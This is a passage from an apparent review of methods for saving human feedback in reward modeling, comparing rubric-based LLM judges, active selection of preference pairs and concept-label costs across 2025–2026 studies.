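The tests are four benchmarks in which one answer is known to be better: RewardBench, RewardBench2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. These are the results for the smaller Qwen3-8B as judge, with two trained reward models for comparison:

| Judge | RewardBench2 (%) | Average of four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.37 | 81.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 78.93 | 82.25 |
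| Qwen3-8B, *Inverse Constitutional AI* | 79.73 | 84.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric from human labels | 80.91 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric from AI labels | 80.54 | 84.42 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.20 | 81.98 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built on Llama-3.1-8B (40M version) | 86.50 | 90.93 |

Xie and colleagues emphasize a comparison on RewardBench2, where Qwen3-8B scores 80.91 percent with rubrics from 70 pairs, while a reward model built on Qwen3-8B scores 78.20 percent after training on 26 million pairs. They describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data.

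The first row of the table undercuts that figure. Without any rubric or preference pairs, Qwen3-8B averages 81.84 percent, almost level with the trained model's 81.98. Since this used no pairs at all, the arithmetic behind the 370,000-fold saving for 70 pairs would make its saving infinite. The rubrics added 2.76 points on average, which removed about 15 percent of the judge's errors. On RewardBench2 they removed about a quarter. But the Arena-Hard prompt, written by hand for another benchmark, also beat the trained model on RewardBench2 without using any of the 70 pairs.

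The source of the labels also made little difference. Rubrics from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, did almost as well as rubrics from human labels. Seventy labels can carry at most 70 bits of information, but the finished rubric has five headings, each with several detailed checks. The labels may have helped select the rubric's contents, but most of those contents must have come from the answers and from Qwen3-32B's earlier training.

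### Feedback that the count leaves out

Developers train chat models like Qwen3-8B on demonstrations and preference data, either directly or by having them imitate a larger model trained that way. If Qwen3-8B learned to judge answers from that feedback, the 70 pairs only add to a much larger amount of feedback that the count omits. The AlpacaEval results suggest the same, since a constitution helped GPT-4o a great deal only when the labels were flipped and so contradicted the model's existing preferences.

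Results with a weaker judge show how much the method depends on that investment. With the same rubrics from human labels, Llama-3.1-8B improved by less than two points on RewardBench2, from 43.80 to 45.36 percent. The reward model in the last row of the table, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, reached 86.50 percent after training on millions of preference pairs, which added more than 40 points. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the limit and call their framework "a performance multiplier".

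Earlier human feedback probably explains only part of the difference between the two judges. Qwen3-8B also reasons at length before it answers, and models can learn to do that from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. These experiments can't separate the effect of people's labels from the effects of training on such problems or on text. They show that most of the performance existed before the 70 pairs were used, but not how many human judgments it took to produce.

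According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people took part only in the first stage of collecting the 26 million pairs, which gathered about one million, and models did all the labeling and filtering in the much larger second stage. Even if people had labeled every pair in the first stage, their labels would outnumber the 70 on the rubric side by about 14,000 to 1. The rubric judge also needs more computing, because it reasons through each case and takes a majority of ten votes on RewardBench2, while the trained reward model computes one score per answer. This extra computing, needed each time the judge is used, offsets part of the saving in labels.

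### What defenders can answer

Defenders can answer the charge of uncounted feedback by pointing out that both sides of the main comparison start from Qwen3-8B, so any feedback that went into that model benefits the trained reward model as much as the rubric judge. Because anyone can now download Qwen3-8B, a developer deciding how many labels to buy next can reasonably ignore the feedback used to make it. This reply is convincing about the developer's next purchase, but it doesn't show that alignment as a whole has needed less human feedback. It also depends on having a capable judge, as the result with Llama-3.1-8B shows.

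Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, to test whether any plausible list of criteria would be enough. On RewardBench2, the judge scored 75.55 percent with no rubric and 82.27 with the full method. The score was 79.11 when the program chose criteria at random from the pool, so about half of the gain came from selecting a varied set. The score was 79.84 with only one draft per pair, and 81.14 with the same criteria in a flat list instead of under headings. Five complete runs on different samples of pairs averaged 82.15 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the result barely depends on which 70 pairs were sampled.

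It is harder to tell from these tests how much the human choice contributes. When Qwen3-32B revised its rubrics without checking them against the label, the judge reached 81.98 percent on RewardBench2, only 0.3 points below the full method. The check mattered more on RM-Bench, where the judge scored 88.11 with it, 85.79 without it, and 85.67 with no rubric at all. Even the unchecked version began with a draft that used the label, so neither result shows what Qwen3-32B could have written from the answers alone.

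A simpler comparison better supports putting preferences into words. Showing the judge, Qwen3-8B, five labeled pairs as examples, with no criteria, lowered its average from 81.84 to 79.32 percent, while giving it rubrics derived from the same kind of labeled pairs raised the average to 84.60 percent.

Results after policy training, in which the judge's verdicts are used to train another model, also favor the defenders. Xie and colleagues had the rubric judge label pairs of answers to real user prompts and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely without fitting a separate reward model. They tested it on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers with those of an older GPT-4. A similar model trained with a Skywork reward model won 55.1 percent of comparisons, slightly more than the rubric-trained model's 54.2.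 After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the Skywork figure fell to 50.3 and the rubric figure rose to 57.0. On AlpacaEval, where the correction covers only length, the gap was much smaller, 42.2 percent to 41.5. The rubric may have helped simply because it asks for concise answers, but part of the defenders' claim is that a written sentence can ask for this. The comparison is weaker because the Skywork figures come from an earlier paper, not from the same controlled experiment.

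Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Open Rubric System*. They trained the same in-house model on the same data, once with rewards from a conventional reward model and once with rewards from a rubric judge. The rubric version averaged 71.3 on five public tests, compared with 68.4 for the conventional version, and most of the gain came from two of the tests.

### Rubric reward models in 2026

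The systems that followed in 2026 generally used more labeled pairs than Auto-Rubric, and several returned to training the judge.

| System | Labeled pairs | Who labeled them |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | People or GPT-4, in separate versions |
| Open Rubric System | About 2,000, plus a small set for specific domains | People |
| CDRRM | 3,000 for the rubric writer and 3,000 more for a trained judge | People and models |
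| C2 | 5,000 | GPT-4 |
| Rubric-ARM | General-purpose part of a set of about 35,600 | People and models |

Jia and colleagues leave the judge untrained and start from an expert-written guide to constructing rubrics. A second model proposes edits to the guide, and a search keeps the versions that agree most often with about 2,000 human-labeled pairs. The editing model receives only the agreement rate, not the pairs. With a large Qwen3 model as judge, the original guide scored 85.4 percent on RewardBench2 and the refined one 90.7. The human labels clearly helped, even though experts had already written down what they thought mattered. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the system averaged 82.6 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 77.6 for the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B. But it scored lower than that model, 75.1 to 78.2, on RewardBench2, the benchmark that Xie and colleagues chose for their main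 comparison.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write a new rubric for each comparison. To make the training data, a larger model lists what separates the two answers in a labeled pair, quoting the relevant passages, and then condenses the list into a few rules. The pairs come from OpenRubrics, which combines human-labeled and AI-labeled datasets. An untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4 percent on three benchmarks without rubrics, 85.6 with rubrics from a writer trained on 1,000 pairs, and 86.0 when the writer was trained on 12,000. Some of what rubrics provide may also be available from longer reasoning. On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues report 74.7 percent for Qwen3-8B without rubrics and 86.1 for the CDRRM judge with them, while Xie and colleagues got 86.9 from Qwen3-8B by letting it reason at length.

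Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether a model can write its own criteria without human guidance. They used 300 difficult comparisons from RM-Bench and a Qwen3-8B judge that they had trained on preference pairs. The judge was right 61.0 percent of the time without a rubric and 62.4 percent with a randomly chosen rubric that Qwen3-8B had written. GPT-5 then rated the rubrics, partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The judge was right 74.7 percent of the time with the highly rated rubrics and 49.3 percent with the poorly rated ones. Qwen3-8B can therefore write useful criteria, but without the label it can't reliably tell them from misleading ones. This supports the claim that people need to say which concepts count, and contradicts the idea that a model only has to write down what it knows.

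Their system, C2, uses preference labels to make that distinction. It finds rubrics that moved the judge toward or away from the labeled choice, then trains one model to write helpful ones and another to ignore misleading ones. Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5 percent on four benchmarks with this method, compared with 74.7 percent for a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which also trains a rubric writer and a judge. It alternates between training the two and rewards each when the final verdict matches the label. Neither system uses rubrics written by people, but both need thousands of preference labels.

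### A list of criteria and a decision

A rubric lists what matters but not how to resolve conflicts between its items. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this leaves to the judge. They used six language models to extract principles from three preference datasets, then compared the verdicts of a model judge that read the whole list with a majority vote in which each principle counted as one vote. The two methods agreed on only 73 percent of comparisons, though they would have agreed on about 53 percent even if their errors had been unrelated. The model judge matched the human label 64.5 percent of the time and the majority vote 60.7 percent. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's own implicit policy rather than the listed principles.

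The principles also left room for interpretation. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison, they still disagreed about which answer it favored in roughly 27 percent of cases. The same model, asked twice, gave conflicting judgments in about 20 percent. A developer who replaces the judge may therefore change the reward without editing the rubric. Auto-Rubric has had a similar problem. Xie and colleagues report 86.3 percent on JudgeBench for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with rubrics from AI labels. Jia and colleagues got 74.3 percent when they tested such rubrics with a newer version of that judge that scored each answer separately.

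Wording the principles better helps. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles early and rewrote mediocre ones using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote then rose to 78 percent, and the vote, a transparent way to combine the principles, was nearly as accurate as the judge (64.6 percent against 65.5).

Some systems now include such a rule. The judge built by Jia and colleagues compares two answers on each criterion separately, on a scale from −2 to 2, and a fixed formula outside the model takes the weighted average. The result is easy to trace, although a language model chooses new criteria and weights for every pair. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instead learns weights for a bank of rubrics, so a reader can see how much each rubric contributed to a score. This is close to the weighted sum of named concepts that supporters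 of concept structure start with, with a language model supplying the concept scores. The weights again have to be learned from preference pairs.

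## The view that better-chosen questions save more than concepts do

Even a bank of weighted rubrics needs preference pairs to set its weights, and developers usually draw those pairs at random. Supporters of better-chosen questions think this random selection is the main source of waste. A reward model trained on ten thousand comparisons can predict the answer to many new ones, and a person who gives the expected answer teaches it very little. These supporters would have a program pick the comparisons but keep the ordinary preference labels and opaque reward model.

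Choosing better questions is appealing largely because it doesn't require explicit concepts. Nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter, so none can be left out. Annotators still only have to pick the better answer, which is quick. The reward model can use whatever its internal numbers capture, including qualities people have no word for. Labeling concepts takes human effort, so it helps only if it saves more effort than it takes, whereas choosing questions mainly takes computing time.

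### Asking where reward estimates disagree

Choosing what people label in this way is called active learning. A single reward model is a poor guide to what it doesn't know, because it returns one score per answer and no sign of how far that score might be off. Active learning therefore keeps several estimates of the reward that all fit the labels collected so far, and repeats four steps:

1. Each estimate predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first answer in each candidate pair.
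2. The program finds the pair on which the predictions disagree most.
3. A person labels that pair.
4. The program updates the estimates with the new label.

Expected information gain makes "disagree most" precise. For a question with answer y, it is

gain = H(y) − average over the estimates of H(y given that estimate).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. H(y) is the uncertainty about the person's answer when the predictions of all the estimates are averaged. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which estimate was right. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues showed how to use this form for preferences in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011).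 Calculating the gain directly requires updating the model for every candidate question and every possible answer, while their method needs only the predicted probabilities.

Suppose there are two equally plausible reward models. Model 1 rewards accuracy and Model 2 rewards length. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Pair of answers | Model 1: chance that the first wins | Model 2: chance that the first wins | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the right model were known (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
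|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and equally long | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Accurate and long, against wrong and short | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Accurate and short, against wrong and long | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The person's answer for the equally matched pair is unpredictable, but it can't help determine which model is right because both models predict an even split. When the accurate answer is short and the wrong one long, the average prediction is again an even split, but the models disagree. If the person picks the accurate answer, the probability that Model 1 is right rises from 50 to 90 percent. The uncertainty about which model is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47, which is the gain of 0.53 in the table. A second answer of the same kind would raise the probability to about 99 percent.

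A program that looks only for unpredictable answers can't distinguish an equally matched pair from a useful one. Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations in which such a rule kept choosing cases with inherently noisy answers. In preference learning, those cases are near ties, on which annotators would split no matter how many answered.

The program finds the useful pair by comparing predictions, without using the concepts of accuracy or length. This is the best reason to doubt that reducing the number of labels needed requires named concepts.

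### A tenfold saving with a 9-billion-parameter model

The largest saving so far comes from an experiment Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on text and demonstrations but not yet on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on topics such as coding, writing and science, plus 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each training prompt produced one comparison between two of the model's answers.

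They compared four ways of using the comparisons. Offline training collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model, and only then improves the language model. Periodic training repeats that process after every 25,600 comparisons, with fresh answers from the improved model. Online training updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so people judge answers from a model that keeps getting better. The full method also trains online, but actively chooses which pairs of answers people compare.

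In online training, the language model was known to improve for a while and then get sharply worse. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for each answer. The usual signal is p − 0.5, where p is the reward model's probability that the answer beats its rival. If p is 0.7, the answer gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. With a nudge of 0.02 (an invented value), these become +0.22 and −0.18. The nudge prevented the collapse without slowing learning, whereas the alternatives they tried, such as a lower learning rate, reduced performance.

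To choose the pairs, they attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own estimate of the reward. Each network has a part that learns and a part whose random weights never change, which helps keep the estimates different where there is little data. The networks together add well under 5 percent to the number of parameters. For every prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers, which makes 120 possible pairs. The program selects the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the 100 estimates. Variance is a simpler measure than expected information gain, but it ranks the pairs in the two-model example the same way, with 0 for the first two and 0.16 for the last.

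One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so choosing between them would have been about wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them would have settled which answer was right.

Question choice accounts for only part of the measured saving of more than tenfold (fewer than 20,000 comparisons, against 200,000 for offline training). Some of it comes from asking about fresh answers, since online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training.

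### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training. Nobody has run either experiment. The projection relies on the formula they fitted to both curves, 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), and extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the study used.

Under that formula, the saving keeps growing whenever b is larger for the new method than for offline training. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold, so a modest error in the fitted curves changes the projection a great deal.

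A preference label carries at most one bit, which also limits how far selection alone can reduce the number of labels needed. If both methods need the same total information, selection could cut that number a thousandfold only if the average offline label carried less than a thousandth of a bit. That could happen late in training, when almost every random pair has a predictable answer, but the measured results don't show that it does.

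### What simulated choices leave untested

All 200,000 choices came from a simulator rather than from people. For each choice, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored the two answers, and a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability decided which one won. The simulator is much larger than the Gemma model, so its preferences are more complex than anything the smaller model starts with. Asghari and colleagues chose it for that reason, hoping their results would carry over to people.

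The simulator is still easier to learn from than most human annotators. Its choices follow the formula that the reward models assume, all come from a single set of preferences, and aren't affected by fatigue or misreading. The simulator also provides the win rates in the final evaluation, so a habit that it favors but people don't would count as an improvement.

Counting labels also leaves out how long each comparison takes to judge. One selected pair was about a 1933 US executive order on gold. Both answers gave the same reason for the order, but one added background on the gold standard and the other added passages paraphrased from the article. A person would have to read both and check them against the article, whereas the near-identical pair that the program ranked lowest would have taken seconds. If selected pairs take three times as long to judge, a tenfold reduction in labels reduces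 the hours only about threefold.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried labels from crowdworkers, though on control tasks rather than chatbot answers. None of the five methods they compared predicted the crowdworkers' choices well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences, since their method assumes a single annotator. An active learner with that assumption may use its questions on disagreements between people, which more labels cannot settle.

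### Rules for choosing pairs

How much feedback a program saves depends on how it selects informative pairs. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared several schemes for ranking 100 simulated items with hidden values. The standard scheme compares random pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model. The best scheme they tested works like a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records. After each round, it scores possible pairs by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins, and favors pairs close to an even match.

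The tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. But with more than 15,000 comparisons available, comparing every item with every other several times gave better rankings than the tournament.

The score p(1 − p), which Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos call an approximation to information gain, measures only how unpredictable the answer is. In the two-model example, the worthless pair and the most useful pair both score 0.25. The score probably works in the tournament because items start with equal ratings, so an even prediction often means that the program hasn't yet learned which item is better. The tournament also has only 100 items, which make 4,950 possible pairs, and the program estimates a separate value for each item. A reward model has to judge answers it has never seen, so the tournament result doesn't establish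 a sevenfold saving for language models.

Zhou and Biyik tested the rules more directly, with simulated labels on twelve control tasks and 60 questions per task. They chose pairs by information gain, by the variance of the predictions, or by the entropy of the predicted answer. Information gain was the only rule under which all five methods of estimating uncertainty did at least about as well as they did with random questions. Its benefit over random questions was clear for an ensemble of five networks (p < 0.001) but not significant for their own method (p = 0.077), which did well even with random questions. Choosing better questions can therefore help less when a method already learns more from each label.

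Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that even the right kind of uncertainty can be irrelevant. If the reward gap between two answers lies between 1 and 5, the range is wide, but the first answer is better throughout it. A gap between −0.5 and 0.7 is known much more precisely, yet it leaves open which answer is better. If the aim is to predict every preference correctly, the next question should be about the second pair. Zhao and Jun report that rules built on this idea needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets. But close calls need many labels, because the number that guarantees a correct ordering grows with the inverse square of the gap. Halving the gap quadruples the labels, and a developer may not care which of two almost equally good answers wins.

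An algorithm can also target the right uncertainty but collect comparisons that do little to reduce it. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe a case with one good answer and two equally bad ones. An existing algorithm has too little data on how the bad answers compare with the good one, so it produces the bad ones more often. But it draws both sides of each comparison from its current behavior, so people mostly compare one bad answer with the other. Li and Yan proved that, with a probability of at least 16 percent, this can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range divided by the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model. For a ratio of 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. They propose comparing an answer from the current model with one from the previous version.

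### When random questions are hard to beat

These cases explain how Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, could find almost no benefit from active learning. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or better at following instructions, using models instead of people as judges. Active learning did not meaningfully improve win rates over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative when a capable model writes fresh answers throughout training.

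Their rule picked the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward, rather than selecting by expected information gain. A large difference may just mean that the model can already predict which answer will win, as when an accurate, long answer is paired with a wrong, short one. The result is strong evidence against assuming that every active rule saves labels, but it doesn't show that the ensemble Asghari and colleagues used fails to save them.

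The rule did help in one fragile case, though it improved stability rather than label efficiency. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless under a safety judge called Beaver, random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, and results varied widely between runs because some collapsed. With active selection, the average barely moved.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) show that the best answer pairs for training a reward model may be the wrong ones for fine-tuning a language model directly. They had 30 models answer each prompt, selected one pair of answers, and had a model judge label it. They then used the labels both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model directly.

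| How the pair is chosen | Gain after fine-tuning | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A small Qwen model against a large one, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains are over the same starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the pairs with the widest uncertainty was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and about the same for reward modeling, where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Choosing pairs with a large plausible difference in quality worked much better, probably because clear contrasts are less noisy examples. With this rule or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training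 on the full set.

The method in the last row of the table challenges the case for saving labels by asking better questions, because it uses no labels and still did slightly better in fine-tuning than any active rule. It always pairs an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. But it produced a poor reward model and lost much of its advantage with other fine-tuning methods, so it can't replace human judgment in general.

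### Choosing which rewards to label

Related work examines which situations to score when scoring them all is impractical. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Which Rewards Matter?* for systems that learn from recorded behavior. They found that the most useful labels keep a system on a good path or help it return after a mistake. Labels for situations that a good system would never reach help little, however uncertain the reward is.

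*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, November 2026) turned this into a method called SURE. For each situation, SURE multiplies a measure of how uncertain the reward is by a measure of how readily the situation leads to others that currently look valuable. It then requests a label for the situation with the highest product, refits the reward model and repeats the process.

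In an artificial problem with 48 possible situations, SURE reached 95 percent of the performance available with full labeling after 12 labels, while choosing uniformly at random took 132. The following table gives the share of situations that each method had to label to reach the same level in two larger tasks:

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way through a large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
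| Making a simulated animal run | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the maze, choosing questions by uncertainty alone saved almost no labels, and adding relevance to the goal cut the number needed by a factor of 19. In the running task, the two criteria contributed more equally. These savings are large, but the environment provided every reward as an exact number. A person who judges essays gives noisier feedback, and it is harder to say which essays lead to which others. The maze dataset also has about four million recorded moves, so even 0.15 percent comes to thousands of labels.

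The uncertainty estimates may also be unreliable for large reward models. Liu and colleagues note that methods from the statistical theory of experiments often approximate the reward model with a simpler one near its current state, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

### The reply from supporters of concepts

Supporters of concept structure can accept most of these results and still argue that the two approaches can be combined. An active learner needs a set of reward estimates and a list of possible questions, and both can involve concepts. Laguna and colleagues already use expected information gain to decide which concept labels to request. A program could also choose whether to ask which answer is better overall or which is more truthful, based on which question would yield more information per minute. The one-bit limit applies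 to each human judgment, so a quick extra question about the same pair may be worth more than a new pair that takes several minutes to read.

The work on better questions also uses concepts, even though its reward models are opaque. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, the model judge rated every answer on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. Training then used only which answer won, not the separate ratings. If people had given those ratings, supporters of concepts would object to collecting the reasons for each choice and then discarding them.

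Their other objection is that a score without reasons is hard to correct. A wide spread among 100 estimates shows that a comparison is worth asking about, but not why the estimates differ. More seriously, active learning can't detect an error that all the estimates share. If all 100 have learned to reward length, they all score the long answer higher, so the expected gain from asking is close to zero and the program selects other questions. A developer who can read a weight for length might notice the mistake and would know where to start correcting it.

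This objection is sound, but only if the relevant concept is on the list. Supporters of better questions can also reserve some of the budget for random comparisons, which would expose a shared error if it is common. They would then need enough new labels to correct the error, and someone would have to work out from the examples what had gone wrong.

No published experiment appears to give both approaches the same human budget. Asghari and colleagues compare opaque reward models with one another, and Laguna and colleagues compare ways of choosing concept labels. The mushroom and flight experiments compare concept feedback with plain preference labels, but not with plain labels for well-chosen pairs. A fair test would use the same annotators for the same number of paid hours and try opaque and concept-based reward models, each with random and with active questions.

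Without such a test, a rough calculation can indicate how few labeled pairs a concept model would have to need. Suppose that with better questions and online training, an opaque model needs 20,000 comparisons. A concept model with ten concepts uses eleven judgments for each fully labeled pair, ten for the concepts and one for the preference. If every judgment takes the same time, the concept model has to reach the same performance with about 1,800 pairs to match the opaque model's labeling time. If each concept label takes only a tenth as long as a preference label, it can use 10,000 pairs.

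## Whether concept labels cost less than the judgments they replace

Critics object that concept structure moves the labeling work instead of removing it, because someone has to supply the concept labels. They are right that the total number of labels doesn't fall unless concepts save a very large number of preference pairs, so the case for concepts depends on whether a concept label costs less than a preference judgment.

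Concepts pay for themselves when

concept labels × price of each < preference labels saved × price of each.

Suppose people label 1,000 pairs on ten concepts, and a concept label costs a fifth as much as a preference label. The 10,000 concept labels then cost as much as 2,000 preference labels, so they save money only if they replace more than 2,000. If the concept model also uses a preference label for each pair, it saves money only if an opaque model would need more than 3,000 preference labels to perform as well. In general, with k concepts and concept labels at a fraction q of the price of a preference label, the concept model saves money only if the opaque model needs more than 1 + kq times as many pairs. The bottleneck model for knee x-rays needed about a quarter as many images as an ordinary network, so labeling its ten findings saved money if noting one of them cost less than 0.3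 times as much as grading the x-ray.

Reusing concept labels across tasks reduces the number of preference labels each task has to save to cover their cost. If ten tasks share the same 10,000 concept labels, each has to save only 200 preference labels. But the list of concepts may change over that many tasks. If every task after the first needs two concepts of its own, each of those tasks adds 2,000 concept labels, which cost as much as 400 preference labels, and the average saving over ten tasks has to reach 560 instead of 200. Old labels can also stop being useful, for example when a newer model makes mistakes that never appeared in the labeled answers.

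### How long a concept label takes

Research on text classification gives some support to the estimate that a concept label takes one fifth the effort of the judgment it replaces. Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (2006), timed people who sorted news stories and newsgroup posts by topic. Labeling a document took 14.3 seconds on average, while judging whether a single word helps to identify the topic took 2.8. People also found 65 percent of the 20 most useful words, compared with 38 percent for a classifier trained on 50 labeled documents.

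A judgment about a word applies to the whole task, so an annotator has to mark "puck" as a sign of hockey only once. A hundred such judgments take less than five minutes. A fully labeled concept bottleneck, by contrast, needs a separate truthfulness label for every pair, so the labeling work grows with the data.

Labels for individual pairs take relatively more time. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, asked people to compare generated images overall and on eight properties. Many answers were "unsure", so the last column of this table divides the time per answer by the share of answers that picked an image.

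| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers that picked an image | Seconds per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 52.7 | 50.5% | 104 |
| Distorted | 56.1 | 68.7% | 82 |
| Photorealistic | 19.4 | 62.5% | 31 |
| Bright | 18.4 | 56.3% | 33 |
| Captivating | 20.2 | 37.5% | 54 |
| Visually compelling | 16.2 | 36.4% | 45 |
| Chaotic | 24.1 | 26.1% | 92 |
| Disturbing | 19.2 | 16.8% | 114 |
| Funny | 12.8 | 1.4% | 914 |

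All eight properties together take 186 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the overall choice. Labeling all eight would therefore save time only if an opaque model needed more than 4.5 times as many pairs. The properties also differ widely in how long they take and how useful the answers are. Asking which image is funnier is the quickest question in the table but almost worthless for these images, although an "unsure" does indicate that two images are close. A developer who asked only about brightness and photorealism would get clear answers in about a third of the time that a clear overall choice takes, but the timings don't show whether those two properties matter to anyone.

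The cost of a concept label also depends on who can provide it. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out that non-experts can easily label some properties of a chest x-ray, while others require a specialized radiologist.

The form of the question also affects how long labeling takes. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took an average of 27.3 seconds to rate a painting but only 10.7 to make a comparison. The advantage shrinks if a model needs more comparisons than ratings. Ten comparisons per painting gave results comparable to those from five ratings and took only 21 percent less time. Still, a developer who wants to collect concept labels quickly should probably ask which of two answers is more truthful instead of asking for a truthfulness score.

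### When a simple comparison did better

Collins and colleagues also tested whether concepts improve a reward model. They used about 5,000 images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One model predicted the average rating directly. The others were concept bottlenecks that first predicted up to twelve properties, eight about the look of the image and four about how well it matched the prompt. The direct model predicted the ratings better from the same number of images, so the concepts would not have saved any human feedback even if labeling them had been free.

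This result is weaker evidence against concept structure than it seems, because AI models supplied all the property labels and may have judged the images differently from people. The concept model's disadvantage also disappeared when people compared the images that each kind of model scored highly. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the concept model's 24.9 percent, and were otherwise unsure. In a second experiment, a fixed rule about three properties decided which images were good. A concept model with those three properties then beat the direct model, and adding the other properties helped little. Concepts can therefore help, but the researchers knew which ones to use because they had written the rule.

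*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with plain preferences using 51 practicing lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three in pairs. Scoring an answer took a median of 4.7 minutes and comparing a pair took 1.9, so three answers take about 14 minutes with the rubric and 6 with comparisons. The comparisons ranked the better answer higher 66.9 percent of the time, while the rubric scores did so 54.2 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. One reason is that two answers received the same score on a given rubric criterion about three quarters of the time.

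Length accounts for much of the gap in accuracy. The better answers were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 pairs again after reversing which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66 percent of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If this held for all the comparisons, their accuracy without the effect of length would be about 56 percent, close to the rubric's score. The comparisons would still be faster, although a lawyer who simply favors the longer answer can choose quickly. The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the kinds of quality the researchers varied. The study is good evidence that expert criteria are slow to apply, but weaker evidence that they miss what makes an answer good.

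### Reasons that cost little extra

In the mushroom experiment, people took longer to compare every feature than to give plain preferences. Other studies suggest that the extra time depends heavily on when people give their reasons. In *PersonaJudge* (2026), 21 evaluators judged chatbot answers in just under a minute each and later explained their thinking aloud. The explanations took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item, about five times as long as the judgments.

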